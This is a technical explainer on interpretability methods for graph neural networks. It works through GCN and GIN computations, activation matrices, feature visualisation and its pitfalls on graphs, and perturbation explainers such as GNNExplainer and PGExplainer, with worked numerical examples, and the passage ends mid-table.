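# Explaining the hidden units of graph neural networks through their activation patterns

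## How a graph neural network computes and what its hidden units are

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Chemists use these networks to predict a molecule's behavior from its atoms and bonds, and other researchers apply them to social networks and citation records. Between the input and the prediction, the network computes several layers of numbers, called hidden units. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, because training only adjusts the network to make its predictions accurate. A small body of research tries to work out what the hidden units respond to. Most of it concerns graph classification, in which the network sorts whole graphs into one of two classes, such as "mutagenic" (causes genetic mutations) and "not mutagenic".

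### From labelled nodes to vectors

In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and each node has a label that names its element. The network takes numbers as input, so each label becomes a one-hot vector, a list with one position per possible label that holds 1 at the node's own label and 0 elsewhere. If carbon and nitrogen are the only elements, carbon is (1, 0) and nitrogen is (0, 1). Some graphs have no node labels. For these, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) starts every node with the single value 1, while *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-hot vector of the node's number of neighbours.

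Unlike a pixel in an image, a node in a graph can have any number of neighbours, in no particular order, and the network should give the same output however the nodes are numbered. Message passing is the usual way to achieve this. In each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with its own vector to produce a new one. After the last layer, a readout function turns all the node vectors into one output for the graph. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the numbering of the nodes does not affect the result. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme.

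The best-known version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. For a single node $v$ its rule is

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\ell} \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{\mathbf{h}_w^{\ell-1}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{h}_v^{0}$ is its one-hot label. The set $\mathcal{N}(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself, because Kipf and Welling give every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, so that its new vector depends on its old one. The degree $d_v$ is the number of edges at $v$, including the self-loop, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$ keeps the sums at well-connected nodes from becoming very large. $\mathbf{W}_{\ell}$ is a matrix of learned weights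 that all nodes share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

A hidden unit is one component of the vector $\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell}$. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\ell}$ produces one unit. Every node uses the same weights, so a unit has one value per node, just as a channel in an image network has one value per position. This value is the unit's activation at that node. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, call hidden units neurons. The networks in this research are small. Xuanyuan and colleagues use two or three layers of 64 units. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, use three layers of 20 units, so their method, INSIDE-GNN, has 60 units to explain.

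Xuanyuan and colleagues used the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) for most of their experiments and GCN for one set of very large graphs, where it trained more stably. *GraphNNK* (2026) describes a GIN layer as adding up the neighbours' vectors without dividing by degree, adding a multiple of the node's own vector, and passing the result through a small ordinary neural network. According to *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), a sum preserves how many neighbours of each kind a node has, an average preserves only their proportions, and a maximum preserves only which kinds are present. A unit built on sums can therefore distinguish a node whose neighbours are three carbon atoms from one whose neighbours are two carbon atoms, whereas averaging would give the unit the same input in both cases.

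### One unit on a three-atom chain

An example input is the chain carbon–nitrogen–carbon, which is the molecule dimethylamine without its hydrogens. With self-loops, the atoms have degrees 2, 3 and 2. In this example, unit A is a first-layer unit with weights of −0.5 for carbon and 1 for nitrogen.

At the left carbon, the atom's own term is −0.5/√(2·2) = −0.25, and the nitrogen next to it contributes 1/√(2·3) = 0.408. The total is 0.158, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The right carbon has the same surroundings, so it gets the same value. At the nitrogen, the atom's own term is 1/√(3·3) = 0.333, and each carbon contributes −0.5/√(3·2) = −0.204. The total is −0.075, which ReLU sets to 0.

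So the unit is on at both carbons and off at the nitrogen. In a chain of only carbons, every term would be negative and the unit would be off everywhere. On this evidence, the natural description of the unit is "carbon next to nitrogen". Someone who looked only at the weights would probably have guessed "nitrogen", which is wrong at every atom in this chain.

The description is a guess from one molecule, and it fails on others. Without the right carbon, the two remaining atoms both have degree 2 and a value of 0.25, so the unit is also on at the nitrogen. In aniline, a six-carbon ring with a nitrogen attached, the ring carbon that holds the nitrogen has two carbon neighbours that pull its sum down to −0.060, so the unit is off at a carbon next to a nitrogen. Even for a unit with two weights, a verbal label needs checking against many graphs before it deserves much trust.

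### How far a unit reaches

After one layer, the value at the left carbon depends on that carbon and the nitrogen. After two layers it also depends on the right carbon, because the nitrogen's first-layer vector includes information from there. Each further layer extends the reach by one edge. A node's ego-graph of radius $\ell$ consists of the nodes within $\ell$ edges of it and the edges among them, and a unit in layer $\ell$ can depend only on that ego-graph. For example, a first-layer unit cannot respond to a whole benzene ring, because the opposite atom is three bonds away. A third-layer unit can respond to the whole ring, depending on the weights.

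In a GCN, a node's value can depend slightly on what lies outside its ego-graph, because the sum uses the degrees of the node's neighbors. The left carbon's sum contains the nitrogen's degree, 3, which counts the nitrogen's bond to the right carbon, and that bond lies outside the left carbon's ego-graph of radius 1. Removing the right carbon therefore changed the left carbon's value from 0.158 to 0.25 in the first layer, where the two carbons should not affect each other. GIN's plain sum has no degree term, so it does not have this extra dependence.

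### The activation matrix

To look for patterns across many nodes, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues record only whether each activation is above zero, not its size. This gives each layer an activation matrix with a row for every node of every graph and a column for every unit. An entry is 1 if the unit is active at that node and 0 otherwise. A single unit would give only one column, so the table below adds a unit B with the opposite weights, 0.5 for carbon and −1 for nitrogen. The last two columns of the table are the activation matrix of the chain.

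| Node | Value of A | Value of B | A active | B active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left carbon | 0.158 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 1 |
| Right carbon | 0.158 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A's value at the carbons is about twice unit B's value at the nitrogen, but the matrix shows a 1 for both. Leaving out the sizes of the values makes the matrix simple enough to search. For a set of 4,337 molecules with 131,488 atoms in total, one layer of 20 units gives a matrix of 131,488 rows and 20 columns. The threshold for calling a unit active can also differ from zero, and Xuanyuan and colleagues choose a separate one for each unit.

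### From node vectors to a class score

The network now has a vector for every atom and must produce one output for the whole molecule. Pooling combines each unit's values over all nodes into a single number, usually their sum or average. For unit A on the chain, the sum is 0.316 and the average is 0.105. A graph made of two separate copies of the chain would have twice the sum but the same average, so with sum pooling the output can depend on how often a pattern occurs.

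The layers after pooling vary between networks. Xuanyuan and colleagues use a single linear layer, in which each class has one weight per unit and the class score is the weighted total of the pooled values, plus a constant. If unit A's weight for "mutagenic" were 2, unit A would add about 0.63 to the chain's score for that class. This design lets us calculate exactly how much each last-layer unit added to each score. Units in earlier layers affect the scores only indirectly, because later layers mix their values first. Morris and colleagues put a two-layer network after the pooling in their baseline models, so even the last-layer units in those models do not each add a separate amount to the score.

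### The graphs in the experiments

Research in this area repeatedly uses the same few collections of graphs. One is BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset that Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built for *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Each graph is a random network with either a ring of five nodes or a five-node "house" (a square with a roof) attached, and the attached shape alone determines the class. Luo and colleagues report 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their table; later papers, including *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), report 1,000. The dataset appeals to researchers because they know which part of each graph determines the right answer.

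Four datasets contain molecules. MUTAG has 188, each labeled by whether it is mutagenic, according to the dataset table in *Omni-Granular Ego-Semantic Propagation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022). Mutagenicity, or "Mutagen", has 4,337 molecules labeled the same way. Luo and colleagues call this larger set "MUTAG", so a result on "MUTAG" can refer to either. AIDS has 2,000 molecules in the version Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use, labeled by possible activity against HIV. BBBP records whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier, the membrane that keeps most drugs out of the brain. *MoleculeNet* (2017) describes over 2,000 compounds in this set, of which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use 1,640.

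The other two datasets come from social networks and have no node labels, so a unit's activation can depend only on the pattern of connections. Each of the 2,000 graphs in Reddit-Binary is a discussion thread, with an edge between two users if one replied to the other. The task is to separate question-and-answer forums from ordinary discussion. Each of the 1,000 graphs in IMDB-Binary shows an actor's network of collaborators, and the class is the film genre, action or romance. The Reddit graphs average about 430 nodes and the IMDB graphs about 20.

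### Two questions about one network

If a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, one can ask why it gave that output for that molecule. Most published methods address this by changing the input and observing the output, and they return a mask, the part of the graph they mark as important. One can also ask what a given hidden unit responds to in any molecule, regardless of the predicted class.

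What a hidden unit responds to and what the prediction depends on are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the other. If both class weights of unit A were zero, the unit would still respond to exactly the same atoms, but no output would depend on it. Deleting the nitrogen from the chain, meanwhile, might flip the predicted class. That would show that the nitrogen mattered, but not whether the network had computed "carbon next to nitrogen", "any nitrogen" or just "an atom with two neighbours", which would lead to different predictions on the next molecule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues criticise input-changing methods in general for querying the network from outside without examining its internal vectors. Their own approach is meant to connect the two questions by searching the activation matrix for groups of units that tend to be active together in graphs of one predicted class.

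## Feature visualisation in image networks and what changes on graphs

Researchers first studied what single hidden units respond to in image networks, where they settled on two techniques, together called feature visualisation. Activation maximisation synthesises an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The other technique searches real data for inputs that activate the unit strongly, called dataset examples. Other researchers have since tested both techniques on people and on networks, with mixed results, and only parts of them carry over to graphs.

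### Activation maximisation step by step

In a survey of the field, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. With an artificial network nobody has to guess which pictures to try, because calculus gives the direction in which to change the picture. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the image and $a(\mathbf{x})$ the unit's activation, the aim is to find

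$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \left(a(\mathbf{x}) - R(\mathbf{x})\right)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on unwanted images. The search starts from random noise and leaves the network's weights alone. At each step the program computes how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \nabla\left(\epsilon_1\, a(\mathbf{x}) - \epsilon_2\, R(\mathbf{x})\right)$$

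The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the list of rates of change, one per pixel. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how much the activation and the penalty, respectively, affect each step. This is gradient ascent, the same procedure that trains a network, applied to the input instead of the weights.

Without the penalty, the search usually produces fine-grained noise. The unit is highly active and the network may classify the image as "bell pepper", but a person sees nothing recognisable in it. The penalty, or regulariser, steers the search towards images people can interpret. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Other researchers blur the image slightly at every step, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale it so that only patterns that activate the unit in many positions survive. Some search only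 among images that a separate generator network can produce. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, optimise an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and apply the technique to intermediate layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Each of these techniques makes the picture clearer by adding an assumption about what pictures look like, so a smooth curve in the result may come from the penalty rather than the unit. Even a clear picture may not be specific to its unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the output for "hartebeest" tends to activate the output for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

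### Dataset examples and facets

Dataset examples need no optimisation and always look natural. Researchers commonly show the nine images that activate a unit most. But a photograph contains many things at once. If a unit is active for a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. A single top example can also mislead. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) plotted the activations of an image classifier's "Siberian husky" output over a standard set of test photographs. The image with the highest activation belonged to the class "Dogsled" and showed several dogs. The output was also high for images with snow in the background.

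Nine examples may also miss part of what a unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied units that respond to several quite different kinds of image, which they call facets. The "grocery store" output, for instance, is active both for rows of fruit and for a shop front seen from the car park. Ordinary activation maximisation tends to mix such facets in one picture, so they started the search separately for each group of similar images. They took the images that activate a unit, computed each image's vector in a late layer, reduced those vectors to two dimensions and grouped them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and began gradient ascent from that average instead of from noise. For hidden units, they used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated the unit most, and found facets in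 every layer, with more in higher layers.

### Tests on people and on networks

A picture of what a unit responds to should help people predict the unit's activation on a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in two laboratory experiments with 10 and 23 participants. Each participant studied reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, compared with 50% for guessing. With dataset examples, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

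That task may have suited photographs, and the main strength of synthetic images could be isolating the cause of an activation, such as the bird without its branch. Several of the same researchers tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They covered part of a photograph, in one of two places, with a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it, and asked 323 people recruited online which version would keep the unit more active. Participants scored about 67% with synthetic images, 66–67% with dataset examples and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Reference images therefore helped a little, but synthetic ones had no measurable advantage in showing causes.

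Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models, and people scored higher with dataset examples than with synthetic images in every model. These tests were easy because they used the photographs with the most extreme activations. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, scores with dataset examples fell sharply and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. This suggests that people had learned much less about the rest of a unit's range than about the top of it.

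Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether feature visualisations can be wrong. They added a small circuit to a trained classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being synthesised, and the altered unit behaves as before on photographs but copies a different unit on synthetic images. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, while the visualisations for the whole last layer changed to ones the researchers had chosen. Because such tampering is unlikely in practice, they also examined an unaltered network, comparing its activations for synthetic images of a class with those for photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, these activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes.

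They also proved that knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum, and its values there, guarantees nothing about its values elsewhere, even if the function is known to be a neural network. For any such function there is another with the same extremes and very different values in between. This is compatible with the 82% that participants scored in practice, because the theorem concerns only guarantees. The limit also matters on graphs. Unit A, the example unit from the three-atom chain, has its highest values at nitrogens with many nitrogen neighbours, but nobody could infer from that alone that in the chain it is on at the carbons and off at the nitrogen.

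Newer methods keep synthetic images close to real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images but only 21% of those from a standard older method, even though the older method maximises the class's output. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images as clearer. The accuracy figure somewhat overstates the method's success, since the images are made to match the activations of real members of the class in the same network. For hidden units, the reference images are patches of real photographs that strongly activate the unit, so the synthesis depends on dataset examples.

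Dataset examples can also be sensitive to the activation threshold used to select them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. High activations are rare, so most of the inputs kept lie just above the threshold, and a small change in it can replace many of them. They propose weighting inputs by $\exp(\beta a(\mathbf{x}))$ instead, where $\beta$ controls how strongly high activations count. The same concern applies to the activation matrix, which does not distinguish barely active atoms from strongly active ones. The weighting could also be applied to graphs, because it needs only a collection of inputs and their activations.

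### Half a bond

Gradient ascent changes its input in small steps, which suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. It can't be applied directly to the bonds in a molecular graph, since two atoms either share a bond or do not. One workaround is to give every possible edge a weight between 0 and 1, multiply each message by the weight of its edge, and run gradient ascent on the weights. However, the best weights may be fractions, which don't correspond to any actual graph.

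A small network with plain sums shows how badly this can go. The input is one carbon and one nitrogen, joined by an edge of weight $a$. First-layer unit D has weight 0 for carbon and 1 for nitrogen, and first-layer unit E has weights −1 and 2. At the carbon, D has the value $a$ and E has the value $2a-1$, or 0 if that is negative. At the nitrogen, D is 1 and E is $2-a$. Second-layer unit F adds the D values it receives and subtracts the E values, which at the carbon gives

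$$a^2 - \max(0,\, 2a-1)$$

F is 0 both without the bond, when $a$ is 0, and with the full bond, when $a$ is 1. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 with half a bond. At the nitrogen, the unit is off for every weight. Gradient ascent would therefore settle near half a bond, and rounding the weight up or down would give a real graph on which the unit is off everywhere.

Trained units may not behave like F, and a penalty can push weights towards 0 or 1. But a fractional result isn't evidence about a real graph until someone rounds it and measures the activation again. Node labels have the same problem because gradient ascent can produce an atom that is 60% carbon and 40% nitrogen. The graph-generation methods XGNN and DISCERN avoid this problem by working with whole nodes and edges.

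### Size, valence and sums without a ceiling

Feature visualisation optimises an image with a fixed number of pixels, but a graph can have any number of nodes. The gradient shows how to alter the existing nodes, not whether to add another, so researchers have to choose the number in advance or repeat the search for several sizes. Trying every graph quickly becomes infeasible as the number of nodes grows. Ten nodes have 45 possible edges and so about 35 trillion possible sets of edges, even before labels are considered, although many of these sets describe the same graph with its nodes renumbered.

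The larger problem with size is that adding neighbours can increase a unit's activation. The table gives unit A's value at a carbon with a growing number of nitrogen neighbours, each bonded only to that carbon. The weights are again −0.5 for carbon and 1 for nitrogen, and the columns differ only in how the layer combines the carbon's own vector with its neighbours' vectors.

| Nitrogen neighbours | Plain sum | GCN rule | Average |
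|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2.09 | 0.86 |

With a plain sum, the value grows by 1 for each nitrogen, so no graph maximises the unit. The GCN's division by degree slows this growth to roughly the square root of the number of neighbours but does not stop it. Only averaging limits the value, here to 1, which the value at a carbon never quite reaches. Images do not have this problem, because pixel brightness has a maximum and the number of pixels is fixed. If the target is the unit's sum over all nodes, restricting the search to valid molecules does not limit it either, because one can add more copies of the same fragment.

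Chemistry limits how many neighbours an atom can have. Valence, the number of bonds an atom can form, is four for carbon, so the row with ten nitrogens describes an impossible molecule. A search that respects valence would stop at four nitrogens around a carbon. It would still return an unusual molecule, since real carbons rarely bond to four nitrogens, and the result would reflect the limit of the search more than the molecules on which the unit matters. Social networks have no equivalent limit on a user's contacts.

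### Missing regularisers and missing pictures

Image researchers control such extremes with regularisers, but the usual ones have no useful counterpart for graphs. Total variation penalises differences between neighbours. In a molecule, a unit often responds to differences between neighbouring atoms, and a strong penalty would favour two identical atoms over the carbon–nitrogen pair that activates unit A. Random shifts and rotations help in images because the network's response can depend on exact position. The closest equivalent for a graph is renumbering its nodes, which doesn't change a graph network's output. Nguyen and colleagues started from an average image, which requires pixels that correspond from one image to the next. Atoms in different molecules have no such correspondence. Their clustering can still be applied to graphs, by grouping the nodes at which a unit is most active by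 their vectors and showing a real ego-graph from each cluster.

Images other than everyday photographs cause similar trouble. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that simple activation maximisation was not enough to give visual insight into networks trained on medical images. The method succeeds with photographs in large part because its regularisers suit them and viewers know what birds and peppers look like.

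A graph also has no natural picture. A drawing program can lay out the same graph as a neat ring or a tangle of crossing lines, and the network does not use the node positions in either drawing. Chemists have a standard way of drawing molecules and can recognise a functional group at a glance, so repeating the online studies with molecules would require participants who can read structural formulas. For a discussion thread of 430 users, no drawing is likely to make a pattern clear to anyone.

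### Graphs that no unit can distinguish

Suppose a search returned a single graph, a ring of six unlabelled nodes. The unit would have the same activations on two separate triangles as on the ring, so the result would not show that it responds specifically to six-membered rings.

Every node in both graphs starts with the value 1 and has two neighbours. In the first layer, each node adds its own 1 to its neighbours' two 1s and gets 3. A GCN would divide each term by 3 and get 1. Either way, every node in both graphs has the same sum and, because the weights are shared, the same new vector. The second layer therefore also starts from identical vectors, and the same reasoning applies to any number of layers and any weights. Since both graphs have six nodes, sum pooling and average pooling each give the same result for both, so the network must assign them to the same class.

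The ego-graphs, however, are different. Within one edge of a node, the ring contains a path of three nodes and the triangle contains a closed triangle. A unit's value can depend only on the ego-graph, but it need not capture everything in it. Here the network cannot detect whether a node's two neighbours are joined to each other.

The same happens in connected molecules. Decalin has ten carbons in two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has ten carbons in two five-membered rings joined by a bond. If the input includes only elements and connections and leaves out hydrogens, the atoms of the two molecules can be paired so that both atoms in each pair have identical activations in every layer. Marking whether each bond lies in a ring can distinguish the molecules, because the central bond lies in a ring in decalin but not in bicyclopentyl. This does not help with the ring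 of six and the two triangles, where every bond lies in a ring.

So a graph that maximises a unit's activation is at best one of a set of graphs that the network cannot distinguish, and a better optimiser or stronger regulariser cannot narrow that set. A careful researcher would test the obvious alternatives before calling a unit a ring detector, or would describe only properties that the network can distinguish.

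### A search with a boundary

One advantage of graphs is that a search for the input that most activates a unit at some node can stop at a known size. A unit in layer $\ell$ depends only on the ego-graph of radius $\ell$ around that node, except that in a GCN, edges leaving the ego-graph have a slight effect through node degrees. In a molecule where no atom has more than four bonds, the ego-graph has at most 5 atoms for a first-layer unit, 17 for a second-layer unit and 53 for a third-layer unit, and rings make it smaller. Units in image networks also depend on limited patches, but in late layers these can cover most of an image with tens of thousands of pixels.

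The boundary is even more useful for dataset examples. One run of the network over Mutagenicity gives a unit's value at every atom in the dataset, and for each of the highest values, one can cut out the exact fragment it depends on. Every such fragment has whole edges and comes from a real molecule. As with the bird and the branch, some atoms in the fragment may merely accompany the ones that matter. In social networks the boundary often helps little, because most of the graph can lie within a few steps of a popular user.

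### The fragments of neural graph fingerprints

Duvenaud, Maclaurin and colleagues (2015) made early use of dataset examples on molecules in *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints*. They started from standard circular fingerprints, which encode a molecule as a long list of 0s and 1s. A fixed hash function assigns each fragment a position in the list, so even nearly identical fragments usually get unrelated positions. They replaced the hash function with a trainable neural layer that adds up the vectors of an atom and its neighbours. After each layer, every atom distributes a total of 1 over the positions of the new fingerprint, and the fingerprint is the sum of these contributions over all atoms and layers.

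Each position in the result is a learned feature that similar fragments can all activate. It differs a little from a hidden unit as defined here, because it is an output computed from the hidden vectors. An atom can add at most 1 in each layer, so extra neighbours cannot raise its contribution beyond that, although a larger molecule can still have a larger total.

To interpret the features, they displayed the molecular fragments that activated each one most. In a network trained on the measured solubility of 1,144 molecules, the feature that best predicted solubility was most active on fragments with a hydroxyl group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen), which attracts water. The feature that best predicted insolubility was most active on repeated non-polar rings. They also trained on two toxicity datasets. The most predictive feature picked out a sulphur atom attached to an aromatic ring in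 one, and fused aromatic rings, a known class of carcinogen, in the other. The procedure did not need a hand-made list of toxic fragments like the one an earlier group had matched units to.

The fragments agree with textbook chemistry, which makes the explanations plausible. But they come from the most predictive features, which are the most likely to show a familiar pattern, and they illustrate only each feature's highest values. Duvenaud and colleagues did not test whether a chemist who had seen the fragments could predict a feature's value on a new molecule. Image researchers later applied this test to their own feature visualisations.

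## How input-perturbation explanations work and how their question differs

Perturbation methods address why the network classified a particular molecule as mutagenic, which the fragments that activate a hidden unit do not explain. These methods weaken or remove parts of the input graph and run the trained network again. The two best-known, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, both search for a mask over the graph's edges, and neither identifies what any hidden unit responds to.

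### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph that is enough for the network to make its original prediction. They state this aim in terms of entropy, written $H$, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. If $Y$ is the predicted class and $G_S$ a subgraph, the aim is

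$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

This difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the subgraph. The first term is constant because the network is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph for which the network's prediction is least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is impractical because a molecule in Mutagenicity has about 30 bonds on average, and there are roughly a billion ways to keep or drop them.

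Ying and colleagues therefore use a soft mask, which gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. The program stores an unrestricted number for each edge in a matrix $M$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes these numbers into the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the adjacency matrix $A$, which holds 1 for every edge and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ to minimise

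$$-\log P\left(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\right) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk})$$

where $y$ is the class the network predicted for the whole graph. The first term is small when the masked graph still gets that class with high probability. It takes the place of the entropy, which would also be low if the mask made the network certain of a different class. The second term is the size penalty. Without it, the search could simply keep every edge. Ying and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005 in all their experiments, and a further penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

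In Ying and colleagues' derivation, a weight is the probability that a random subgraph contains the edge. The search should then average the network's uncertainty over many random subgraphs, but it runs the network only once, on the average graph. This shortcut is safe if the uncertainty is a convex function of the weights. They acknowledge that it is not convex, but report that the search often finds good explanations anyway. Unit F, from the discussion of half a bond, is an example of how the shortcut can fail. Its value averages 0 over the two real graphs but is 0.25 on the average graph.

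A second mask covers the node features, with one weight for each element in the case of molecules. Setting an unwanted feature to 0 can be a poor way to remove it, because an important feature may already have values near 0. The program instead replaces it with values $Z$ drawn at random from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

$X_S$ contains the real features of the subgraph. A feature keeps its real values where the mask $F$ is 1 and gets random ones where $F$ is 0.

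After 100 to 300 steps, the program discards the edges with low weights and, for graph classification, keeps the largest connected piece. It sets the cut-off so that the explanation has a size fixed in advance, which was 10 for the real datasets. For a molecule from Mutagenicity, the result contained a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. For question-and-answer threads on Reddit, it contained two or three users, each connected to many others.

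A small sufficient mask can still misrepresent the network's rule. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) gives a toy example in which a model predicts whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. GNNExplainer kept a single black edge. That edge alone produces the answer "more black", so the mask meets the objective, but it doesn't show that the model compares two counts.

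### One network for all masks

GNNExplainer starts a new optimisation for every graph. PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, instead trains one small neural network that predicts masks for all graphs. For each edge, this network receives the last-layer vectors of the two nodes it joins, $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$, and returns a number $\omega_{ij}$. The edge's weight during training is

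$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A large $\omega_{ij}$ makes a weight near 1 likely, and a small temperature $\tau$ keeps most weights close to 0 or 1. The weighted graph goes through the original network, and training adjusts the small network until the predictions match the original ones across many graphs. PGExplainer has a size penalty too, but no feature mask.

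Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph in a single pass, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in Luo and colleagues' tests. It is also more consistent. In the chain carbon–nitrogen–carbon, the two carbons have identical vectors, so PGExplainer has to give both bonds the same score, whereas separate edge weights can differ. In one Mutagenicity example, GNNExplainer marked the carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer marked both NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues consider PGExplainer's result better because carbon rings are common in both classes.

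PGExplainer does use hidden units, since the vectors $\mathbf{z}_i$ are the activations of the last layer, but only to decide which edges to keep. Its training target is the output, and the resulting mask does not show what any component of $\mathbf{z}_i$ responds to.

### Gradients and class activation maps

Two older techniques from image networks come closer to the hidden units. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted both to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. A gradient map measures how much the class score would change if a node's input vector changed slightly. It sets negative rates of change to zero and takes the length of the resulting vector.

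A class activation map combines the activations in the last layer. For node $n$ and class $c$ it is

$$L^c[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c\, F_{k,n}\right)$$

where $F_{k,n}$ is the activation of unit $k$ at the node and $w_k^c$ is the unit's weight for the class. This requires a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so that each unit has a single weight per class. A variant called Grad-CAM replaces the weights with average gradients, which makes it usable in earlier layers and in other networks.

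The two maps can differ completely. The table shows both for unit A on the three-atom chain, with the unit's sum over the atoms, 0.316, as the class score.

| Atom | Gradient map | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|
| Left carbon | 0.500 | 0.158 |
| Nitrogen | 0.816 | 0 |
| Right carbon | 0.500 | 0.158 |

The gradient map ranks the nitrogen highest because its input affects the unit at both carbons. The class activation map gives the nitrogen a score of zero because the unit is inactive there, even though the unit would not activate at either carbon without the nitrogen. A last-layer activation depends on a node's whole ego-graph, but the class activation map assigns all of it to the central node.

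Pope and colleagues tested their maps by removing every marked node and measuring the loss of accuracy. Removing the nodes marked by gradient maps caused the largest average loss. But on the three molecular datasets, these maps marked more than 99% of the atoms on average, so the test removed nearly the whole molecule. The gradient maps were also almost the same for both classes. The class activation maps for the two classes hardly overlapped, but together they still covered more than 90% of the atoms.

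Gradients and soft masks are closely related. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which each neighbour adds a separate amount to the score, equal to its input times the gradient. In this case, the best mask for GNNExplainer's objective keeps exactly the edges with positive amounts. Real networks mix the contributions of different edges, so the two kinds of explanation can differ.

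Class activation maps therefore fall between the two families. They use the activations of hidden units but sum them using class weights, so the result explains the output. The sum combines units that respond to quite different fragments into one number per atom.

### Deleting a bond from the chain

The contrast is easiest to see when the score is a single unit whose behaviour we already know, so we use the summed unit A again. We can delete the bond between the nitrogen and the right carbon in two ways, because a GCN divides each message by a factor that depends on the nodes' degrees. The program can either recompute the degrees for the new graph, or keep the old degrees and only block the messages along that bond.

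| Bonds left in the chain | Score with recomputed degrees | Score with original degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| One | 0.500 | 0.287 |
| None | 1.000 | 0.333 |

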